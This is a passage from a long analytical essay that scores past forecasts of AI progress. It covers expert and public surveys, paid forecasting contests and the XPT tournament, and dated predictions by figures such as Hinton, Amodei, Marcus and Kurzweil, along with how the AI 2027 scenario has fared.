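| | 2023 | 2045 | By 2026 |
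| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 |
| | 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last date comes from Todd, who cites the December 2024 survey. OpenAI's solution was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The solution came 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before the median date. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

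Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, and a rival team that used AI on closely related problems, relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. People arguably did much of the work, but a human mathematician who completed a proof with someone else's strategy would still have solved the problem. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

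A median of 2054 is consistent with some chance of 2026, since someone who gives an event even odds over 30 years might reasonably give it a few per cent in the first two. The same rapid improvement in mathematical reasoning also caused all five misses in the table, so they are closer to one miss than to five. Still, it was a large miss on a subject close to the respondents' own, because many AI researchers have mathematical training and some work on mathematical reasoning.

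The mathematics results also change how the 2016 and 2022 surveys compare. Alexander found the 2016 respondents far more accurate than those in 2022, but the 2016 group expected AI to prove theorems publishable in top journals in 2066 and to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, in 2051. The 2022 respondents gave dates of 2037 and 2027. These changes were among the largest between the surveys, and both were in the right direction. Researchers in 2022 had apparently learned something from the previous six years, even though they misjudged what AI could already do.

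### What the public expected

Two surveys from this period asked non-experts about human-level AI in terms close enough to compare. Walsh (2018), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, used Müller and Bostrom's definition, machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. He asked 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics researchers and 548 readers of a news article about AI. These were the median years:

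| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics researchers | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| News readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The readers expected human-level AI to arrive more than 20 years earlier than either group of researchers did. They were also much more confident that it would arrive this century. The date by which they saw a 90% chance of it was earlier than the date by which the researchers saw a 50% chance.

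Walsh's readers had chosen to read about AI, so they were not typical of the public. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed a more representative sample of 2,000 US adults in 2018. They asked how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person does today. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The median respondent therefore thought human-level AI was more likely than not within ten years, while researchers in AI Impacts' most recent survey at the time gave it a 50% chance by 2061.

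Both surveys show the same pattern, so the public almost certainly gave earlier dates than researchers in the late 2010s. It is less clear that the two groups were forecasting the same thing.

Part of the gap in the US survey could come from the definition, since "almost all" tasks is an easier standard than AI Impacts' "every task", and Zhang and Dafoe did not require machines to be cheaper than people. But when Zhang and other colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2019 with a definition close to the public survey's, the researchers still gave a 50% chance by 2060. The form of the question doesn't explain the gap, because Zhang and Dafoe asked for probabilities by set years, a format that leads researchers to give later dates.

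A more serious problem is that some people say 50% when they don't know, and the 54% given for 2028, the first date on the list, is suspiciously close to that. If many respondents started near 50% and then raised their answers for the later years, as logic requires, the result would look much like the one Zhang and Dafoe got. It would be evidence that the public was unsure, not that it expected human-level AI by 2028.

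Walsh gave everyone the same wording, but people may also have pictured different machines and so answered different questions. A researcher who reads "most human professions" may think of how current systems fail, such as a robot that can't pick up an unfamiliar object, while someone outside the field may think of a demonstration or a film. Experts can also find such wording unclear. One of Müller and Bostrom's respondents wrote back that they could not tell what a "typical human" was, and Müller and Bostrom later thought that they should have explained what they meant by "most".

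The gap also depends on which experts one compares with the public. The news readers gave a date of 2039, almost the same as the 2040 that Müller and Bostrom's experts had given to the same question four years earlier. Walsh's AI researchers, who were mostly not drawn from AGI conferences, gave a date 21 years later than those experts, a difference about as large as the gap between the researchers and the readers.

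Nobody can yet say which group was more accurate. Walsh's readers forecast 2039 and his AI researchers 2061, so the readers will have been closer if AI reaches his standard before 2050, and the researchers if it does so later. AI researchers as a whole have since moved towards the readers' date, to 2047 in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, even though that survey set a higher standard than Walsh did. This shift favours the readers, but it doesn't show that they knew more, because people who expect every new technology to arrive soon will be right about the ones that do.

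The public no longer expects faster AI progress than AI developers do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a survey by the AI company Anthropic, 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of Anthropic's staff.

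## Forecasting contests of 2021 and 2022, scored

Surveys don't reward accuracy, but the organisers of two contests in 2021 and 2022 paid for accurate forecasts about AI, and we now know some of the outcomes. In the second contest, AI experts and superforecasters also answered the same questions at the same time, which a fair comparison requires.

### Steinhardt's contest on benchmark scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well the best AI systems would do on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. Prizes averaged about $20 per person for each forecast.

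Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, became the usual test of whether anyone had predicted the progress of language models. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, MATH consists of problems from contests for the best American high school students, and most college-educated adults would solve well under half of them. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, and random guessing scores about 25%. The other two benchmarks tested whether AI could recognise what happens in a video and whether it could recognise images altered to fool it.

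| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

When the contest began, the best scores were 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU. The forecasters expected both to rise but greatly underestimated how fast. Both results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% chance of containing them. The forecasters overestimated progress only on the altered images.

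The MATH error was so large partly because of luck. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. The previous best score was 7%, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). If Google had published Minerva a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high instead of far too low. But the forecasters had not expected a score of about 50% until 2025, so they would still have been wrong about the following years, and Minerva's timing doesn't explain the error on MMLU.

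Low pay doesn't seem to explain the errors either. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a 25% chance that it would be higher than the score Minerva reached in 2022.

### What AI researchers expected in 2021

Nobody collected forecasts from a group of AI researchers for comparison. The best evidence is what Steinhardt wrote in 2021, before the results came in. The forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 had surprised him, and he wasn't sure even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. He also thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

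Steinhardt concluded in 2022 that the typical AI researcher would have done even worse than the paid forecasters. He recorded his surprise in advance, so it is good evidence about one researcher, but he based his view of other researchers on conversations and on his impression of where he stood among his colleagues.

In July 2022 he published his own forecasts of the best scores in June 2023, which turned out to be 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He had given a 41% chance that the MATH score would be lower than it was and a 66% chance that the MMLU score would be, so both results were well within what he expected. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again badly underestimated MMLU, even though they had a month longer and could have read his forecasts.

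Steinhardt's knowledge of the field helped him in at least one way. A year before the result, he called Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5% on MMLU too low, because someone could reach 74.2% by combining the strengths of two existing models. He also correctly predicted that most of the improvement on MMLU would come from larger models, though he forgot that developers would also train them on more data.

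These results changed Steinhardt's mind about experts. He suggests that the researchers he was thinking of in 2022 were chatting in hallways, and that experts forecast better when they have to write down probabilities and stand to gain from being right. This is plausible, but he was one volunteer forecasting two benchmarks, and researchers willing to publish forecasts may be better at forecasting than other researchers.

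Some experts also have the advantage of confidential information, as a comment on his article shows. One participant declined to forecast MMLU because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. They could have made a nearly perfect forecast for 2023, but only by using information they had a duty to keep secret.

### Who took part in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease, and related near-term events. The organisers wanted to know whether experts and superforecasters could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the next few years accurately agree about the distant future.

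The XPT had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The tournament's full report lists the experts by field: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 89 superforecasters completed the survey before the tournament. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* mistakenly reverse the numbers, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

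The organisers looked for experts at university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts judged their expertise from their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The experts were not typical of their fields, because 44% of them had worked on existential risk for more than 200 hours in the previous year. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in such risks.

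It is also unclear how much some of the AI experts knew about building AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning". McCluskey dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, and according to the full report, the experts included well-published researchers from leading laboratories. But they also included graduate students and think-tank researchers, so a domain expert in this tournament was not always someone who built AI or researched how it works.

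According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. Few AI experts answered some of the questions most relevant to AI timelines. Hadshar reports that nine gave a date for advanced AI and only five gave probabilities for AGI.

### How the tournament worked

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for another round of debate and revision. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments, and could revise once more.

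There were 59 questions, many of which asked about several dates. This is probably why the institute's later count is 172.

The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. Because forecasts about 2100 couldn't be scored for decades, on some questions they rewarded participants for correctly predicting other participants' answers. They also rewarded persuasive written arguments. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, far longer than people usually spend on a survey.

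Participants still rarely changed their minds, and several who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement blamed the format. They debated in writing with teammates they mostly knew only by username. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast about pandemics. Replies often took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten the details. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions.

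### Results on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. Four were about what AI could do. Three of these asked for the best score on a benchmark: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages of text. The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated how likely each group had thought these outcomes were:

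| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These figures appear to be the probabilities each group gave to AI doing at least as well as it did. If so, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many questions, because results would fall above its median forecast as often as below it. Both groups therefore underestimated AI, the superforecasters by much more than the experts. The experts gave the actual outcome a higher probability on all four questions.

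The margin on MATH may be less exact than it looks. Steinhardt reports that the AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. The Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) closed with a best score of 94.8%. If the tournament used the same score, those percentiles would imply that the experts gave a score that high only about a 5% chance, not 21.4%. Either the tournament counted a lower score, or the institute averaged the experts' individual probabilities and a few very optimistic experts could have raised the average.

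Steinhardt had already judged in 2023 that the experts were ahead. The 2024 scores did not exist yet, so he compared both groups' forecasts with the latest ones on Metaculus, which had an extra year of information. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. Both groups' ranges were too narrow, which is common among inexperienced forecasters but surprising in superforecasters.

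### Why the superforecasters expected less

Part of the AI experts' lead may have come simply from having heard about Minerva, which scored 50% on MATH shortly before the first forecasts were due. In the first stage, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for the 2024 score at only 55%, which Steinhardt attributes to their having missed Minerva. A superforecaster could make up for this by reading one article.

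The superforecasters raised their MATH forecast a great deal by the final stage. At least one participant cited the errors in Steinhardt's contest as a warning "to not underestimate future progress". Their final forecast was still lower than the experts', so news alone can't explain the gap.

McCluskey's further explanation is that many of the superforecasters he met suspected the recent advances were hype of the sort that had led to disappointment before. Their suspicion was sensible, given how badly Simon's and Minsky's dates had turned out. Superforecasters do well in politics partly because they ask how often similar things have happened. For most of AI's history, asking this would have kept them from making bold forecasts, but it failed them when progress sped up. McCluskey believed this time was different but found it hard to show them why.

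The two groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve. Their forecasts for the same three benchmarks by 2030 hardly differed, according to a passage of the full report that McCluskey quotes. Both groups may have expected AI to be close to the maximum score by then.

According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the median for experts of all kinds was $60 million. Astral Codex Ten cites a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, so both forecasts were already too low in 2023, though the experts' only slightly.

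Both groups made stranger forecasts for 2030, expecting the most expensive training run to cost between $100 million and $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. That is less than three times the leaked figure for GPT-4. A reader who checked the full report found that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after the discussions, while the superforecasters had raised theirs only a little. The experts' first answers were probably better, so debating with superforecasters seems to have made their forecasts worse on this question.

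### Results on climate technology

The experts' optimism about technology served them badly on climate. These were the median forecasts for 2024 that the Forecasting Research Institute compared with the outcomes:

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, megatonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

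The experts and the superforecasters both expected too much progress, and the experts were further off each time. The experts' forecast for hydrogen was $4 too low, compared with $3 for the superforecasters. Their forecast for carbon capture was 60 times the actual amount, compared with 32 times for the superforecasters.

The climate results suggest a less flattering explanation of the AI results. Experts may expect more progress from the technology they work on than outsiders do, which would make their forecasts look insightful when a field moves faster than anyone expects, as AI did, and too optimistic when it moves more slowly.

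The AI experts and the climate experts were different people, and the tournament had only nine climate experts. Hydrogen and carbon capture also depend on building expensive plants, so climate experts may know the science without knowing how soon companies will pay for them. An AI expert who had just read about Minerva had a specific reason to expect higher scores. The six results are consistent with general optimism about technology, but also with AI experts' real knowledge of AI and climate experts' poor judgement about the economics of green energy.

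### Results on all 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had almost identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the difference between a median participant and one slightly above the median. This difference was not statistically significant.

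Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual participants. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Even the participants' median forecasts showed only weak signs of beating the no-change rule, and they did not beat the trend rule. Tetlock's political experts had lost to a similar trend rule two decades earlier.

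The overall tie is therefore weak evidence about AI forecasting. Everyone who gave a low probability to the use of a bioweapon scored well, even if they knew no biology, and questions like this bring the groups' averages together. Predicting no change would have done terribly on MATH, since it would have put the best score in 2024 at about 50%. The overall average hides the experts' better forecasts on AI and their worse forecasts on climate.

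### The educated public

The institute also surveyed a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is the clearest gap between any two groups, and it matches Tetlock's finding that political experts easily beat undergraduates.

The gap covers all topics together, including AI, climate and weapons. The institute's summary gives no separate figure for the public on AI, so the gap there may have been different. The superforecasters were less accurate than usual on AI because they expected too little change. Members of the public who expected every technology to advance quickly could have done well on those four questions and badly on most of the others.

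The gap also reflects more than knowledge, because the participants had prizes to win, teammates to correct them and months to revise their answers. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that a better comparison would be to put academics from unrelated fields through the same tournament. If they did as well as the experts, effort and discussion would explain most of the public's poor score.

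The public's probabilities also depended heavily on the format of the answer, at least for rare events. Another commenter pointed out a test in which people who gave the risk of human extinction as odds, such as one in a thousand, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who gave it as a percentage. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers, but thought it would be smaller among the tournament's participants, who had more settled views or more practice with probabilities.

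### The dates they gave for human-level AI

The tournament asked for timeline forecasts too, and the experts again expected AI sooner. One question defined advanced AI as a single system that could do four things: pass for human in a two-hour conversation with someone trying to catch it out, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn a particular Atari game in 100 hours of play or less. Hadshar gives median dates of 2046 for the AI experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. Another question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would have affirmed by a given year that AGI existed:

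| By | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 9% | 1% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20.5% |
| 2100 | 87% | 74.8% |

The medians in the middle column come from only five AI experts, so one person's change of mind could have moved them a lot. The experts also disagreed more as the tournament went on. The standard deviation of their answers to the Bostrom question roughly tripled, while the superforecasters' fell by about 42%. Debate seems to have brought the superforecasters, but not the experts, closer to a common view.

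Superforecasters were as sensitive to wording as AI researchers are in surveys. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely AGI was by 2070, this time defining it as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters' median was 13%, lower than the 20.5% they had given for Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists. In the same survey, about 38% of them agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it at least an even chance by 2070.

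Some of this is reasonable, because the new definition was stricter and Bostrom might have a low bar for AGI. But the difference between 2070 and 2072 can't explain why a tenth of the superforecasters agreed that AGI was coming and then called it unlikely. The AI experts were inconsistent in the same direction, with a median of 20% by 2070, although 23 of them answered the survey instead of five. Neither forecasting experience nor knowledge of AI seems to have made people's timelines consistent.

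### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The participants who forecast 2024 best did not agree about 2100, so their record doesn't show which long-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of long-run risks. It found no pattern across the groups, and the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about each risk were all close to zero and statistically insignificant.

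The test may not have been sensitive enough to find a connection. Many of the 38 questions were easy for everyone, so the ranking of participants may have depended more on luck than on skill. The beliefs in question were mostly about extinction and catastrophe, not about when AI would reach human level. Even a perfect ranking might not have helped, because the organisers found that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so those indicators could hardly show which group was right.

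A later project by the institute ran into the same difficulty. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director about it. About half of the project's 22 participants put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the rest put it at about 0.1%. They spent between 50 and 100 hours on the subject and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Learning the answer to the best question they found would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

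The worried group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics a 90% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. Although the groups nearly agreed on this long-run timeline, their forecasts of what would follow differed by a factor of 250, so disagreement about timelines was not the main reason for that gap.

The choice between the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts has practical consequences. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to ask whether faster scientific progress would do more good than harm, given that it might also make engineered pandemics easier to cause. The domain experts' forecasts implied an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. On the experts' figures, speeding up science could be a mistake for anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than about 100 years of present welfare,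 a threshold that is far higher on the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters. The scores published in 2025 gave no reason to prefer either group on this risk, even though the experts had been less wrong about AI, so readers must choose between them on other grounds.

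## Dated predictions by researchers, executives and sceptics since 2010

Arguments about whether to trust AI experts often turn on what a few famous people said in talks and interviews, rather than on surveys or tournaments. Some of the best-known predictions were too early and others were too late:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Failed |
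| Elon Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | 2025 | Failed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | 2025 | Depends on the wording |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed the deadline; the share at his own company had passed 80% by May 2026 |
| Rémi Coulom, 2014 | Computers may need ten years to beat top Go players | 2024 | Happened in 2016 |
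| Yann LeCun, 2022 | Models trained only on text will never learn that an object moves with the table it rests on | Never | GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023 |
| Gary Marcus, July 2025 | A forecast of rapid AI progress in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | None | OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026 |

### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Gans, an economist who was in the audience, recalls that Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, two other leading AI researchers, were on stage and did not object. The New Republic quotes Hinton as adding a caveat about timing: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

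Critics usually point out that there are now more radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, marks the prediction as missed because the number of radiologists in the US rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that radiologists' average salary reached $571,000 in 2025.

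But Hinton predicted that AI would do better than radiologists, not that hospitals would employ fewer of them, and in 2025 he said he had been speaking only about analysing images. The number of radiologists therefore tests his advice, not his forecast. Gans makes a similar distinction and thinks only the forecast was within Hinton's expertise. Even if Hinton had been right about the images, hospitals would probably still have needed radiologists, because diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time and the US public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

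The forecast was also wrong under the narrower interpretation. Most AI programs for radiology look for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. AI may be more reliable than a skilled radiologist on certain images, but Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that it would still make some mistakes that people would not.

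### Musk, Altman and Amodei

Musk's prediction failed outright, though AI's uneven abilities make "smarter" hard to define. A yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*, grades it "mostly false". By then, Musk had already extended his deadline by a year and become more confident. During 2025, he said that AI "smarter than any human at anything" might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure".

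Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, so strictly speaking nothing could have proved him wrong. AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction as missed. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a more mixed year. General-purpose agents, which could book a trip or fill in a spreadsheet, struggled to find users, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had annualized revenue of over $500 million by September. If programming agents count as workers, Altman was arguably right.

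On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He expected that programmers would still decide what a program should do and how to design it. He did not specify whose code he meant.

If he meant everyone's, he was clearly wrong. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* gives a preliminary average of 51.9% across the companies it studied in the second quarter of 2026, more than six months after his deadline.

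If he meant Anthropic's code, he was closer but still too early. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated, about seven months after the forecast, that AI wrote 90% of the code on some teams but only around half across the company. The estimate counts code merged into shared projects, not throwaway scripts. By May 2026, eight months after his deadline, the share had passed 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, though that figure doesn't show whether it had reached 90%.

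Amodei has defended the forecast more strongly than these figures support. In autumn 2025 he told an interviewer that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then, when pressed, said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people had misunderstood him. He called 90% of lines of code "a very weak criterion" and said it was far from 90% of what software engineers do.

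Redwood Research interpreted Amodei's words as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months. That gives him a Brier score of 0.65², or 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%, but much better than the 1 he would get if his missed prediction were treated as certain. Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

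Amodei has also made a good forecast. As Patel reminded him about three years later, he had expected systems that would be hard to distinguish from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had happened, but had assumed that such a system could also automate much of white-collar work.

### Predictions that were too late

Coulom had written one of the strongest Go programs in the world when he gave his estimate to *Wired* in 2014, adding that he didn't like making predictions. Less than two years later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Few people knew more about computer Go than Coulom, but his knowledge came from programs like his own. DeepMind combined those programs' search method with neural networks, which improved play much faster than refining the old programs had. Expertise in current methods can be a poor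 guide to future progress when someone is about to find a better method.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on a podcast in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text what happens to an object when someone pushes the table under it, because no text explains this. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. If LeCun replied that a correct answer doesn't prove understanding, it would be unclear what result could show that his prediction was wrong.

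In 2023, language models could not solve a word puzzle that asked for a sequence of 20 words in which certain words repeat two or three times in a row. The researcher Jessica Taylor thought that year that models might solve that exact puzzle by 2025, but probably not every similar puzzle that people find easy. She later judged that she had been wrong, mainly because she had not foreseen models that reason at length before they answer.

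The largest errors were again in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, thought in 2025 that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" were likely to emerge within a year. Todd reports that Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, dismissed this forecast in July. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months later. Schmidt was far closer than Marcus, although he was about two months too early if his year began in July, and a world-class mathematician arguably does more than solve problems.

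Todd, who expected faster progress than most people, had given only a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027. Aidan McLau, posting online in 2024, had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. Todd's event happened and McLau's did not, which gives Todd a Brier score of 0.86 and McLau 0.36, where lower is better. A list of hits and misses would count only McLau's forecast as a miss, because Todd had not predicted that anything would happen.

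### When the sceptics were right

Marcus also made a sceptical prediction that came true. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had chosen for a bet. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as correct and suggests that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, a reading comprehension test.

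Many sceptical claims have no date. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that making models larger had failed to produce AGI. This was true, but so far no other method has produced it either. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, he told Hoffmann that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". That claim is hard to score without knowing how small the returns had to be, or by when.

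Other sceptics have given dates that are too distant to check. In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that AGI felt about a decade away, and Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, put it "decades away or longer". Both will have been wrong if AGI arrives in 2028, but if it has not arrived by 2034, Karpathy's forecast will still be open and Ng's will look right. Neither can be counted as a failed prediction in the meantime, whereas an optimist who says "next year" can be proved wrong within twelve months.

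### Kurzweil's predictions

Ray Kurzweil published well over a hundred predictions for 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In 2010 he graded his predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of 147 (86%) as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 study of timeline forecasts, asked volunteers to grade them too, and they judged only about 42% to be true or weakly true.

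Some of the gap comes from vague wording, but some predictions were plainly wrong. For example, Kurzweil expected that in 2009 people would create most text by dictation. His predictions were less accurate over twenty years than over ten. When Armstrong organised a second round of grading in 2020, volunteers judged about a quarter of the predictions for 2019 true or weakly true, and more than half false.

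Many of these predictions concerned computers in general, so they are weak evidence of how well Kurzweil can date human-level AI. His best-known AI date is 2029, when he expects a machine to pass the Turing test. GPT-4.5 has passed a five-minute version, but Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor requires much longer interviews, and AI Forecast Ledger still lists the prediction as pending.

### How the AI 2027 scenario has fared

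*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over programming at a leading company and then improves itself to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with several colleagues, including the superforecaster Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo already had a good reputation for a similar piece from 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests that someone who missed the date on that piece could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". (Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also worked on *AI 2027*.)

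The scenario contains enough numbers for its authors to estimate how fast events are moving compared with the story. At a pace of 75%, for instance, a year of the story takes 16 months. In February 2026 they put the pace at about 65% for the predictions about 2025, some of which did much better than others:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
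| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best SWE-bench score was 72% when they made the forecast, and it then rose only about a fifth as much as they expected. Revenue has since moved even further ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

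In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. It had also stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included its large miss on SWE-bench, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. The February figure also depended on how the project averaged its results. It gave each category of prediction equal weight, but weighting each prediction equally would have given higher figures, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

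Their political predictions did worse. The story has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the authors found no sign of this. They called their forecast of how much the public would care about AI their biggest error, though they suspected that they had picked a poor survey to measure it. The leading companies also hadn't reached the level of security described in the story.

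Even a perfect measure of pace would not show how well the authors forecast AI, because the scenario was not their median forecast. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, but Lifland's median at the time was 2030. If AI reaches that level in 2028, the scenario's date will have been too early and Lifland's median too late.

### Commercial motives

A company leader who forecasts rapid progress is also promoting a product. Redwood Research points out that Amodei had an incentive both to suggest that progress was fast and to claim that his forecast had come true. It trusts precise figures in Anthropic's official documents more than his remarks in interviews. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, and Redwood worries that the company will be slow to admit a mistake if this larger forecast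 fails.

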